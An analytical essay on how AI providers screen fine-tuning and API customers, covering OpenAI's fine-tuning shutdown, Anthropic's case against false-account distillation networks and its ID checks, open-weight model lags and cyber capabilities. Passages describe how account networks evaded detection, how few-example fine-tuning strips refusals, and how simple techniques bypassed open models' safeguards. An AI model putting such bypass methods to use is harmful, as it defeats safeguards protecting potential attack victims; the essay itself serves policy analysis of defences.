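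On 7 May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the service in three steps, listed in its *Deprecations*. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to start jobs that day. Organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new job.

Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and its list of planned retirements doesn't include GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini. A harmful tuned version of either could therefore remain in use well after January, so OpenAI will need to keep monitoring tuned models after it stops training them.

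OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that writing better prompts is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

Those reasons concern capability, cost and demand. OpenAI did not cite safety, and the timetable is not evidence of a safety motive, because companies winding down a product often close it to new customers first. One developer suggested in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* that the company wanted to save money, and another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, thought it was short of computing power.

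Demand may have been low partly because none of the models OpenAI still let customers tune was newer than April 2025. A company choosing between a tuned GPT-4.1 and an untuned GPT-5.5 might well have picked GPT-5.5, even if it would have liked to tune it.

Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, whom Sawers quotes, argued that most companies now work on prompts and software around the model, while a small group of AI companies with their own specialists and chips train models more than ever. Those AI companies can do without OpenAI's service and are also the most able to train a model outside its supervision.

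### Past use as a screen

The closure timetable works as a crude screen, whether or not that is its purpose. Between May 2026 and January 2027, OpenAI allows fine-tuning only by customers who have done it before. This check is easy to run and requires no identity documents. It also stops anyone who decided after 7 May to train a harmful model and has only a new account.

Past use is weak evidence of good intentions. Egler and colleagues built malicious models on OpenAI's service, and a criminal who had done the same would also count as a past user. The July condition added little protection, because under OpenAI's wording a single request to an old fine-tuned model would apparently have been enough to count as active. A malicious newcomer could also buy or steal an account with the right history.

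The rule also excludes every honest newcomer. Suppose that 2,000 organisations have fine-tuned before, 4 of them malicious, and that 500 new ones would like to start, 5 of them malicious. Refusing all 500 stops 5 of the 9 malicious customers but also excludes 495 honest ones, a precision of 1%. An identity check would at least give honest newcomers a way to gain access.

### Microsoft's approval for looser filters

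Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, and in May it still listed the GPT-4.1 family for tuning. A customer whom OpenAI turned away that month could have gone to Microsoft to tune the same model. Customers first need a subscription to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which they can create for free.

Microsoft has also used a past-user rule. In the blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), the company promised current customers that they could keep tuning those two models until at least the end of September. New customers had until 31 March 2026 to qualify by starting a fine-tuning job. Microsoft presented this as extra time for customers who had built products on the models, and the post didn't mention misuse.

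Microsoft is stricter about the filters around a model than about who may train one. Like Google's, its filters are separate from the model, so a customer who trains away the model's refusals still has to get past them, unless Microsoft has agreed to loosen them. The filters help only against harms they can detect. Microsoft also runs abuse monitoring to find customers who break the rules.

To get the filters loosened, a customer must have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. Microsoft then requires an application form, with separate versions for the filters and abuse monitoring. It sets further conditions, which may be stricter for customers who want monitoring turned off on some advanced models. According to Microsoft's 2025 description of the process, applicants chose their intended use from the form, applied from their organisation's email address, and could expect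 an answer in 5 to 10 business days, sometimes longer.

The requirement to have an account team excludes small customers. In *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application* (坂井, 2025), a customer asked about the status of an application, and a Microsoft moderator replied that the option was only for managed customers and suggested contacting the sales team to become one. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected* (nonplasmic, 2025), another customer said the filters caused constant problems and asked for help after Microsoft refused to remove them. That refusal may have been reasonable, since the customer wanted no filters at all.

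A hypothetical two-person company summarises injury reports for courts, and the filters keep blocking its legitimate work because the reports are full of violence. The company spends $200 a month on Azure, or $2,400 a year. If an account manager costs Microsoft $150,000 a year and looks after 50 customers, each customer costs $3,000 a year to manage. Microsoft would therefore lose money by managing this company, even before computing costs. If the owners spend ten hours on the application and value their time at $60 an hour, applying costs them $600, or three months of their Azure bill, and they may still not be approved.

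Microsoft's account teams know what a customer does and whom to call if something looks wrong, and a large customer has a valuable contract to lose. But a customer's size is poor evidence that its reason for wanting looser filters is genuine. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue accepts individuals after an identity check and a review, which shows that a provider can consider small customers for reduced safeguards without assigning each one an account manager.

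## Anthropic: false accounts and identity checks

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 false accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. In April it began asking some users for a passport or other identity document. The case illustrates how determined customers can get past weak sign-up checks, although nearly all the evidence about the copying comes from Anthropic.

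### Sixteen million exchanges

The three companies allegedly used distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The process resembles supervised fine-tuning, except that Claude wrote the example answers and the companies trained their own models. They therefore needed a lot of ordinary access to Claude, but not a fine-tuning service.

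Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically censored topics | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
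| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, operating a computer, vision | Data attached to the requests matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Technical data, plus timing that fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek sent under 1% of the requests, but some were unusually valuable. In these, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and it could use the grades as the reward in its own reinforcement learning.

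Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that ran networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. It mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned. The 24,000 accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might make in a few weeks, so many of them probably looked unremarkable on their own.

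Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attributions and said that other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms, but it didn't publish the underlying records. It competes with the accused companies and used the announcement to argue for chip export controls. None of the three companies had responded publicly or to reporters when TechInformed covered the accusation. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, since distillation itself is common, though the use of false accounts is easier to condemn.

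Anthropic also warned that the copied models probably wouldn't keep Claude's safeguards, which is plausible given how easily further training weakens refusals. But Claude's safeguards still applied to every request the copiers sent, so the copiers presumably gained more in general skills than in answers Claude would have refused to give.

### How Anthropic noticed

The pattern of requests revealed the campaigns. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all exercising the same narrow skill, look like an attempt to collect training data. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their traffic at co-ordinated times.

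Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Ordinary customers also try new models, but thousands of unrelated customers rarely switch at the same time.

Patterns of use set the traffic apart from normal customers', and the employees' public profiles helped Anthropic work out who was responsible. None of the clues it described came from an identity document. This doesn't prove that document checks would have failed, because Anthropic hadn't introduced them yet. They might have made the networks smaller or more expensive to run.

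In response, Anthropic built more software to detect such patterns and shared technical clues with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes most exploited to set up false accounts.

### When Claude users must show identification

Anthropic began checking identity documents in April for a few uses of Claude. A spokesperson said the checks followed activity that suggested fraud or abuse, according to Business Today (2026). In June the company published a new privacy policy, effective 8 July, that covered identity documents and face scans. Another spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said the checks were for a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and let them appeal instead of losing their accounts outright (SC Media's *Anthropic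 updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026)).

Identity checks could help honest users. Suppose Anthropic flags 1,000 accounts, of which 800 are false. If it bans them all, 200 honest users lose access. If it asks for identification instead, perhaps 180 of the honest users pass, and so do 40 of the false accounts, by finding someone with a real passport. Anthropic then bans 20 honest users and 760 false accounts. The share of bans that are correct rises from 80% to 97%, but 40 false accounts stay open.

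In the August 2026 version of *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic said it might also ask for identification when someone wanted to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. Individuals need an original government photo document, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects expired documents, scans, digital identity cards and student cards. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

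Persona, which OpenAI also uses, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy or store them. Anthropic sets the rules on how long Persona keeps the images, but its instructions don't give a specific period.

Users who fail an identity check because of a blurred photo or an unreadable document can try again several times and then ask for help through a form. A ban is a separate decision, which users can appeal to Anthropic's safeguards team. Banned users can still log in to appeal, delete their accounts or export their data, though Anthropic may restrict exports depending on the violation.

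Anthropic has become less specific about why it bans people after a check. In June, *Identity verification on Claude* listed four reasons: repeated violations of the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, breaking the terms of service, and being under 18. By August, it listed only repeated violations of the policy or the terms. The longer list would have been more useful to an honest user preparing an appeal.

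### Objections to the checks

Many of the objections concern the face scans. Persona may turn a selfie into a "facial geometry template", a set of measurements that software can compare with other photos. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that such data may count as biometric information under American state privacy laws. According to PPC Land, European law gives biometric data special protection, and Illinois has its own biometric privacy law. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet legal and safety obligations, and never to train models. This addresses misuse by Anthropic but not theft. Keeping the images at Persona protects them if somebody breaks into Anthropic, but contractors can be breached too, as one of Discord's was in 2025.

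Some users distrust Persona because Founders Fund, an investment firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes an earlier answer from Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, who said that Thiel had no board seat or role in operations. The missing retention period seems a better reason to worry than an investor's stake, which is poor evidence that the investor can see customers' passports. It is unclear how widely users share these objections, since Biometric Update's description of an "overwhelmingly" hostile community came from an AI summary of one Reddit thread.

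Others worry that Anthropic will pass their data to governments. In its instructions, Anthropic promises not to share identity data with anyone except its fraud-prevention partners unless valid legal process requires it. Its general privacy policy is looser. According to ConductAtlas, a website that compares versions of companies' policies, Anthropic may share personal data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, deal with fraud or enforce its terms. The previous policy already allowed some disclosures for safety and fraud, so the change was smaller than some users feared. But Anthropic could easily reassure people by stating in the policy that the stricter promise applies to passports and face scans.

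According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July changes cover only the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans. They don't cover its developer platform, even though the copying networks sent traffic through the API. The organisation checks that Anthropic had added by August address the problem more directly, if it applies them to developers.

### Companies controlled from unsupported countries

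Anthropic allows people to use Claude only in listed countries, which do not include China or Russia. In September 2025 the company extended the ban to organisations that unlisted countries control, wherever those organisations operate. The extended ban, set out in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in unsupported regions. Anthropic argued that governments there could force companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that companies could use foreign subsidiaries to access its models and distil them.

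Indirect ownership makes the rule hard to apply. Suppose a Shanghai group owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two stakes gives the group 36% of the firm, but it can outvote everyone else at both levels. The rule's broader wording about control should cover this firm, even if the 36% alone would not. To trace that control, Anthropic would need both companies' ownership records in addition to the name, address and registration number it asks organisations for.

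The rule also applies to individual employees. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that people who work for a company registered in an unsupported country may not use Claude, even if they live in a supported one. Russian media had reported this as a new restriction starting on 12 November 2026, when an updated usage policy took effect, but Meduza compared the May and November versions of the country list and found them identical.

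The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reported that Russian users had been complaining of bans since 1 October, including one who had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Bans on people inside Russia follow from the published rules, but the complaints that came later in the month are harder to explain. A Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa said that Anthropic charged him for his subscription and, two days later, suspended his account immediately after he uploaded his passport. Russians in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences (Meduza, *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification*, 2026).

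Anthropic's published rules don't mention citizenship, and the company hadn't commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them. Some people with Chinese passports passed the same check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans. The man in New Zealand might have opened his account in Russia or worked for a Russian company, or Anthropic's software might have treated his passport as proof that he lived in Russia.

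A passport is the wrong document for checking this rule because it shows citizenship, whereas Anthropic's restrictions depend on where users are, who employs them and who owns the employer. A visa or a local employment contract would be better evidence, and Anthropic could ask for one before banning a customer whose passport is the only warning sign.

### Exemptions for biology and cybersecurity

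Anthropic runs real-time safeguards that can block or limit Claude's answers, including some that vaccine researchers and security engineers legitimately need. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, let the company give trusted users a model with fewer safeguards if it first set criteria for choosing those users and showed that other controls gave equivalent protection. The company suggested combining vetting with secure access, monitoring, stored records and an incident response plan.

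Vetting is therefore only one of several controls in this approach. That is sensible, because impostors exploited Anthropic's security research programmes to open false accounts. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of those accounts were exempt from its safeguards, but someone who poses as a security researcher to get an ordinary account could tell the same story to get an exemption, which would be more useful to them. A confirmed employer and a specific project are harder to invent than a job title, and monitoring can reveal whether the customer is doing the work described.

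### Bulk copying and a single tuning job

Identity checks are much better at obstructing a network of accounts than a single customer. Suppose it costs $50 to find a willing person with a genuine passport and get one account through the check. A network of 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million, and replacing banned accounts would add to that. Someone who wants to fine-tune a model to write malware needs only one account, which would cost $50, or $150 if the provider caught the first two attempts and the third succeeded.

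Even the larger sum might not stop a company that would otherwise spend tens of millions of dollars to develop the same abilities. Recruiting 24,000 people would be a bigger obstacle, since any of them could reveal the scheme. All of this assumes that one person can verify only one account. OpenAI has such a limit, but Anthropic's instructions don't mention one.

Size also makes a network easier to notice. Imagine that each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a slip that exposes it, such as reusing a payment card from a banned account. If the slips are independent, the chance that a network of 24,000 avoids all of them is:

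0.999^24,000 ≈ 4 × 10^−11

A single account has a 99.9% chance of escaping notice. In practice, slips tend to come in groups, because accounts in a network share cards, software and schedules. This makes a network somewhat more likely to escape notice altogether, but one discovery can also expose hundreds of accounts.

A fine-tuning customer with ten harmful examples leaves hardly any pattern across accounts, because the provider sees only one upload and one payment and has no similar customers to compare them with. But the provider has the whole training set and can test the finished model, whereas Anthropic had to infer the copiers' aims from millions of scattered requests. Inspecting the job is therefore a better response to this customer than looking for networks of accounts, although even thorough inspections miss many malicious jobs.

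Anthropic sells fine-tuning through Amazon, where customers open an account with Amazon, so Anthropic may not see their documents. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to people who reach Claude through cloud companies, and Anthropic can limit or end their access if it suspects a violation. But someone Anthropic has banned from its own service could apply to Amazon under the same name, and Amazon would need to know about the ban to refuse them. The technical clues that Anthropic shares with cloud companies might help Amazon identify that person, though a network address is much easier to change than a passport.

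## Open-weight models: fine-tuning without the developer's permission

The strongest objection to screening is that a customer whom Google or Amazon turns away can download an open-weight model and fine-tune that instead. In late 2026, this objection is largely correct for the closed models that customers can fine-tune, because most of them are older and weaker than the best open-weight models. It is less convincing for the newest closed models, which lead the open ones by roughly three to seven months.

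### Tinker, a host for open models

Downloading a large model is much easier than fine-tuning it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters, which take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Holding the model in memory would require 13 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, and fine-tuning it would require more. At $3 an hour per chip, renting 13 chips costs $39 an hour. An organised group could easily pay this, but many people wouldn't know how to spread a training run over 13 chips.

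The American start-up Thinking Machines fine-tunes open-weight models for its customers through a service called Tinker. It launched Tinker with a waiting list in October 2025 and opened it to everyone that December. The December announcement, *Tinker*, invited people to sign up and announced the addition of Kimi K2 Thinking, then the largest model on the service. It did not mention an identity check or any question about what the customer wanted to train.

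Like other fine-tuning hosts, Thinking Machines receives the training data and can stop a job. It could also test a model during training, since customers can already query their models on Tinker before training ends. It would lose control of the model if the customer exported the trained weights, because a LoRA adapter works with any copy of the same public model.

Screening by a host like Tinker would mainly stop people who lack the skill to fine-tune a model without one. Others could rent chips or try a less careful host. Moonshot has some influence over hosts through its licences. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, some companies that sell access to the newer Kimi K3 must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use those agreements to require customer checks. But a group that tunes the model only for internal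 use needs no agreement, and a criminal group would probably ignore the licence anyway.

### How far behind open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, he took its score on an index of general ability and found when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

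The lag depends on when one measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That possibility matters for comparing the laboratories but not for screening, since customers can't fine-tune unreleased models.

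Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed frontier models by an average of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, a group that measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a person. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimated a lag of 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can manage doubles about every 5.5 months, so their advantage is:

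2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open model can manage one of about 7 hours. Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with the length of task they can manage doubling every 3.9 months. Open models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued, but that seems doubtful because Epoch's estimate of the lag has grown slightly.

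Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not. A customer who was refused fine-tuning access and turned to an open model would discover the difference only when the model failed at a new task.

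All these figures compare open models with the best closed ones, which customers can't fine-tune. The newest OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune is GPT-5, which Microsoft sells. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Someone whom Microsoft refuses to let fine-tune GPT-5 can therefore download GLM-5.2, a more capable model, and fine-tune that instead.

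Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is the hardest case to judge. By Raschka's count, a closed model first matched Kimi K3.1 Pro one day before Gemini 3.8 Flash came out. Flash models aren't Google's most capable line, so Kimi is probably at least as good overall. A customer refused permission to fine-tune Gemini might still miss its speed, its price or some narrower skill.

### The gap in hacking ability

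General scores can hide differences in dangerous skills, and most recent measurements of those skills concern hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, open models had been 6 to 10 months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's cyber index to place the newer GLM-5.3 relative to closed models.

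| Measured by | Ability | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | Best open models | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
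| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't make clear whether open models lag more in hacking than in general. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking. The closed models may have pulled ahead after that, since AISI described the advances of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as some of the largest it had seen.

A lag measured in months also doesn't show what the weaker model can't do. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In one, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best closed models achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.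 The other test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, and the two best closed models succeeded in 6 and 7.

A refused customer who turns to an open-weight model with a 10% success rate can partly make up for it by retrying, since ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. In a real network, unlike the simulated one, failed attempts might alert the defenders. But if the open-weight model can't produce the most serious kind of exploit at all, retrying won't help, and screening access to the closed model would deny the customer something they couldn't get elsewhere.

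That advantage seems to have been brief. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use it first. In September Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. In October Epoch AI reported that for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates.

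GLM-5.3 is still behind the best closed models at longer attacks. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model.

A malicious user may not need to fine-tune an open model to misuse it. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the government testers got similar results with other open models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally.

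Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run of its network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Some malicious users will therefore choose an open model and never apply for access to a closed one, so developers won't be able to screen them.

### Testing the worst case, and removing dangerous data

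A developer can estimate what people might do with an open model by tuning it for dangerous purposes before release. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its gpt-oss model, in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. The tuned model was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

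These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The reasoning is that a release does little extra harm if people can already download something nearly as good. This is reasonable for a single release, but every developer can make the same argument about a model slightly better than the last one, and many small increases can add up to a large one. The study is also too old to be of much use in judging current open models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model that came out more than a year after o3.

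To make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training before publishing the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the predecessor (9.5 of 57.5 points). Hacking probably depends too much on general programming skill for a developer to remove hacking ability and keep that skill. Filtering may work better in biology, where a developer could leave out the details of dangerous pathogens without making the model worse at most other tasks.

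In principle, missing knowledge protects better than a refusal, which fine-tuning on a handful of examples can remove. To restore missing knowledge, a customer has to find it and teach it to the model, which takes more data and expertise. A customer who already has a large collection of attack code might manage that, and judging by the 81% score, there wouldn't be much left to teach.

### What a few months are worth

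Sceptics of screening argue that it delays attackers by a few months at most and harms defenders. Z.ai argues similarly against restricted models such as Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen, it wants advanced defensive tools to be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just to customers a few closed developers choose. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

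Supporters reply that those months matter most, because they come when an ability is new and nobody has prepared for it. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic used it that way in April, when it gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before similar models became public. Vulnerabilities still have to be fixed after they are found, though, and not everyone can do that quickly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

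The disagreement depends partly on how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Suppose a new closed model makes a certain attack possible, and open models catch up five months later. Without screening, one malicious customer would carry out the attack each month for two years, for a total of 24 attacks. A perfect screen stops the first five, but the other 19 customers use open models. If every attack does the same damage, the screen prevents about 21% of the total damage.

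Now suppose that defenders use the five months to fix enough flaws to halve the damage of every later attack. Counting an early attack as 1, the total damage is:

without the screen: 5 + (19 × 0.5) = 14.5

with the screen: 19 × 0.5 = 9.5

The screen now prevents 34% of the damage because it stops the worst attacks. If the five refused customers wait and attack later with an open model, their total damage is 24 × 0.5 = 12, and the screen prevents 17%. If the defenders have fixed nothing by then, the screen prevents no damage.

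The sceptics are therefore right when an open model can already do what the customer wants, or when the customer can wait until one can and defenders make no use of the delay. The first condition holds for most of the closed models now offered for fine-tuning. It would also hold for a newer model if the customer only wanted help with a simple task, such as writing convincing scam emails, which open models have long been able to do.

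Supporters are right when the closed model has a dangerous ability that no open model has, customers can tune it or use it with fewer refusals, and the delay lets defenders reduce the harm. OpenAI's and Google's restricted cyber models may meet these conditions. A fine-tuning service for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra might also meet them if anyone offered one. The advantage would last beyond the first few months if closed developers kept producing new abilities before open developers did, because each new ability would start another period of preparation.

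Honest customers can switch to open models too. A researcher whom Google wrongly refuses can tune one on Tinker and may lose little. The worse open models are as substitutes, the more harm a screen prevents and the more damage a mistaken refusal does. Providers therefore have most reason to invest in careful checks and appeals for the models that are furthest ahead of open ones.

Governments could reduce displacement by restricting open models, but the United States shows little sign of doing so. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models doesn't cover open ones. If open developers learned to remove dangerous knowledge more thoroughly than Moonshot did, open models could lag behind closed ones in those areas for years,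 and screening the customers of closed models would become much more valuable.

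## Tiered screening for fine-tuning: the proposals and a worked example

Google DeepMind has published a fairly specific proposal for vetting customers that covers fine-tuning, but it is not binding, and the US bills of 2026 deal mainly with incidents and model copying. The worked example below uses invented numbers. In it, checking only the riskiest 5% of applicants stops 80% as many attackers as checking everyone, and refuses 5% as many honest customers.

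### Google DeepMind's access review

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step process a developer could use to limit a dangerous model to approved people and uses.

1. The developer decides which uses justify access, weighing the benefits against the harm it can foresee.
2. The customer submits a statement of intended use for review, much as many universities make researchers submit plans for experiments that could also help someone build a weapon.
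3. The developer checks the customer's identity document, searches terrorist lists and news reports for the name, and reviews the customer's past queries.
4. After approval, the developer looks for activity that doesn't fit the statement. Warning signs include a sudden jump in use, a new account owner or a connection from a sanctioned country.

Shah and colleagues suggest that a customer who wants to fine-tune such a model might have to give the dataset to the developer's staff, who would run the job and test the result before releasing it. The aim is to prevent anyone from adding dual-use capabilities to a model without oversight. They note that risky datasets may be much harder to detect than harmful prompts, because fine-tuning attacks can take many more forms. They also mention Safe LoRA, a method that restricts the customer's weight changes to directions that seem not to affect safety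 training.

The proposal has drawbacks. Staff would have to handle every job, customers with confidential data might object, and an honest newcomer has no past queries to review. Shah and colleagues call their whole approach exploratory, and they set no limit on waiting times or mistaken refusals. Google has since opened tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash without announcing any such review, though it may have judged that model too weak to need one.

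Another developer has made a vaguer promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that covers NeMo Customizer, Nvidia's tuning tool. In it, the company promises KYC checks for "users with high output needs" and limits on fine-tuning frontier models without safeguards. Volume is a poor trigger for checking fine-tuning customers, since ten examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals. The evaluation scored the framework 0% on whether it shows in advance that its containment measures would be sufficient.

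### The EU's voluntary code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice describes one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code lists eight examples of safety measures, including cleaning the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and staging access, for instance by "limiting API access to vetted users". The vetting example concerns access to a model in general, and a developer could meet its obligations without vetting users.

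The law behind the code is binding, but developers can show compliance without following the code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would be covered, so a small company that hosts fine-tuning of other developers' models would probably not be.

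Rules for people who modify models probably won't fill the gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that removing a model's guardrails takes too little compute to reach any threshold for a "significant modification". It also argues that restricting open-weight models would leave the same weakness in hosted models, since customers can remove safeguards wherever a provider sells fine-tuning.

Developers don't have to apply the code's security measures to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. A fine-tuning provider with a tiered scheme could use the same comparison to decide which models need customer checks.

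### American laws and bills

California, New York and Illinois have enacted binding laws on the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer could describe its customer checks in the safety framework it publishes, but that is different from being required to check customers.

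The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* is the bill in Congress most concerned with false accounts. It targets foreign companies that copy American models, as Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing. As introduced, it counts unauthorised copying as an attack if the copier evades access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms of use that forbid training other models on the model's answers. The government would publish a list of attackers and could impose sanctions on them. Developers could choose to report attacks to the Commerce Department in confidence.

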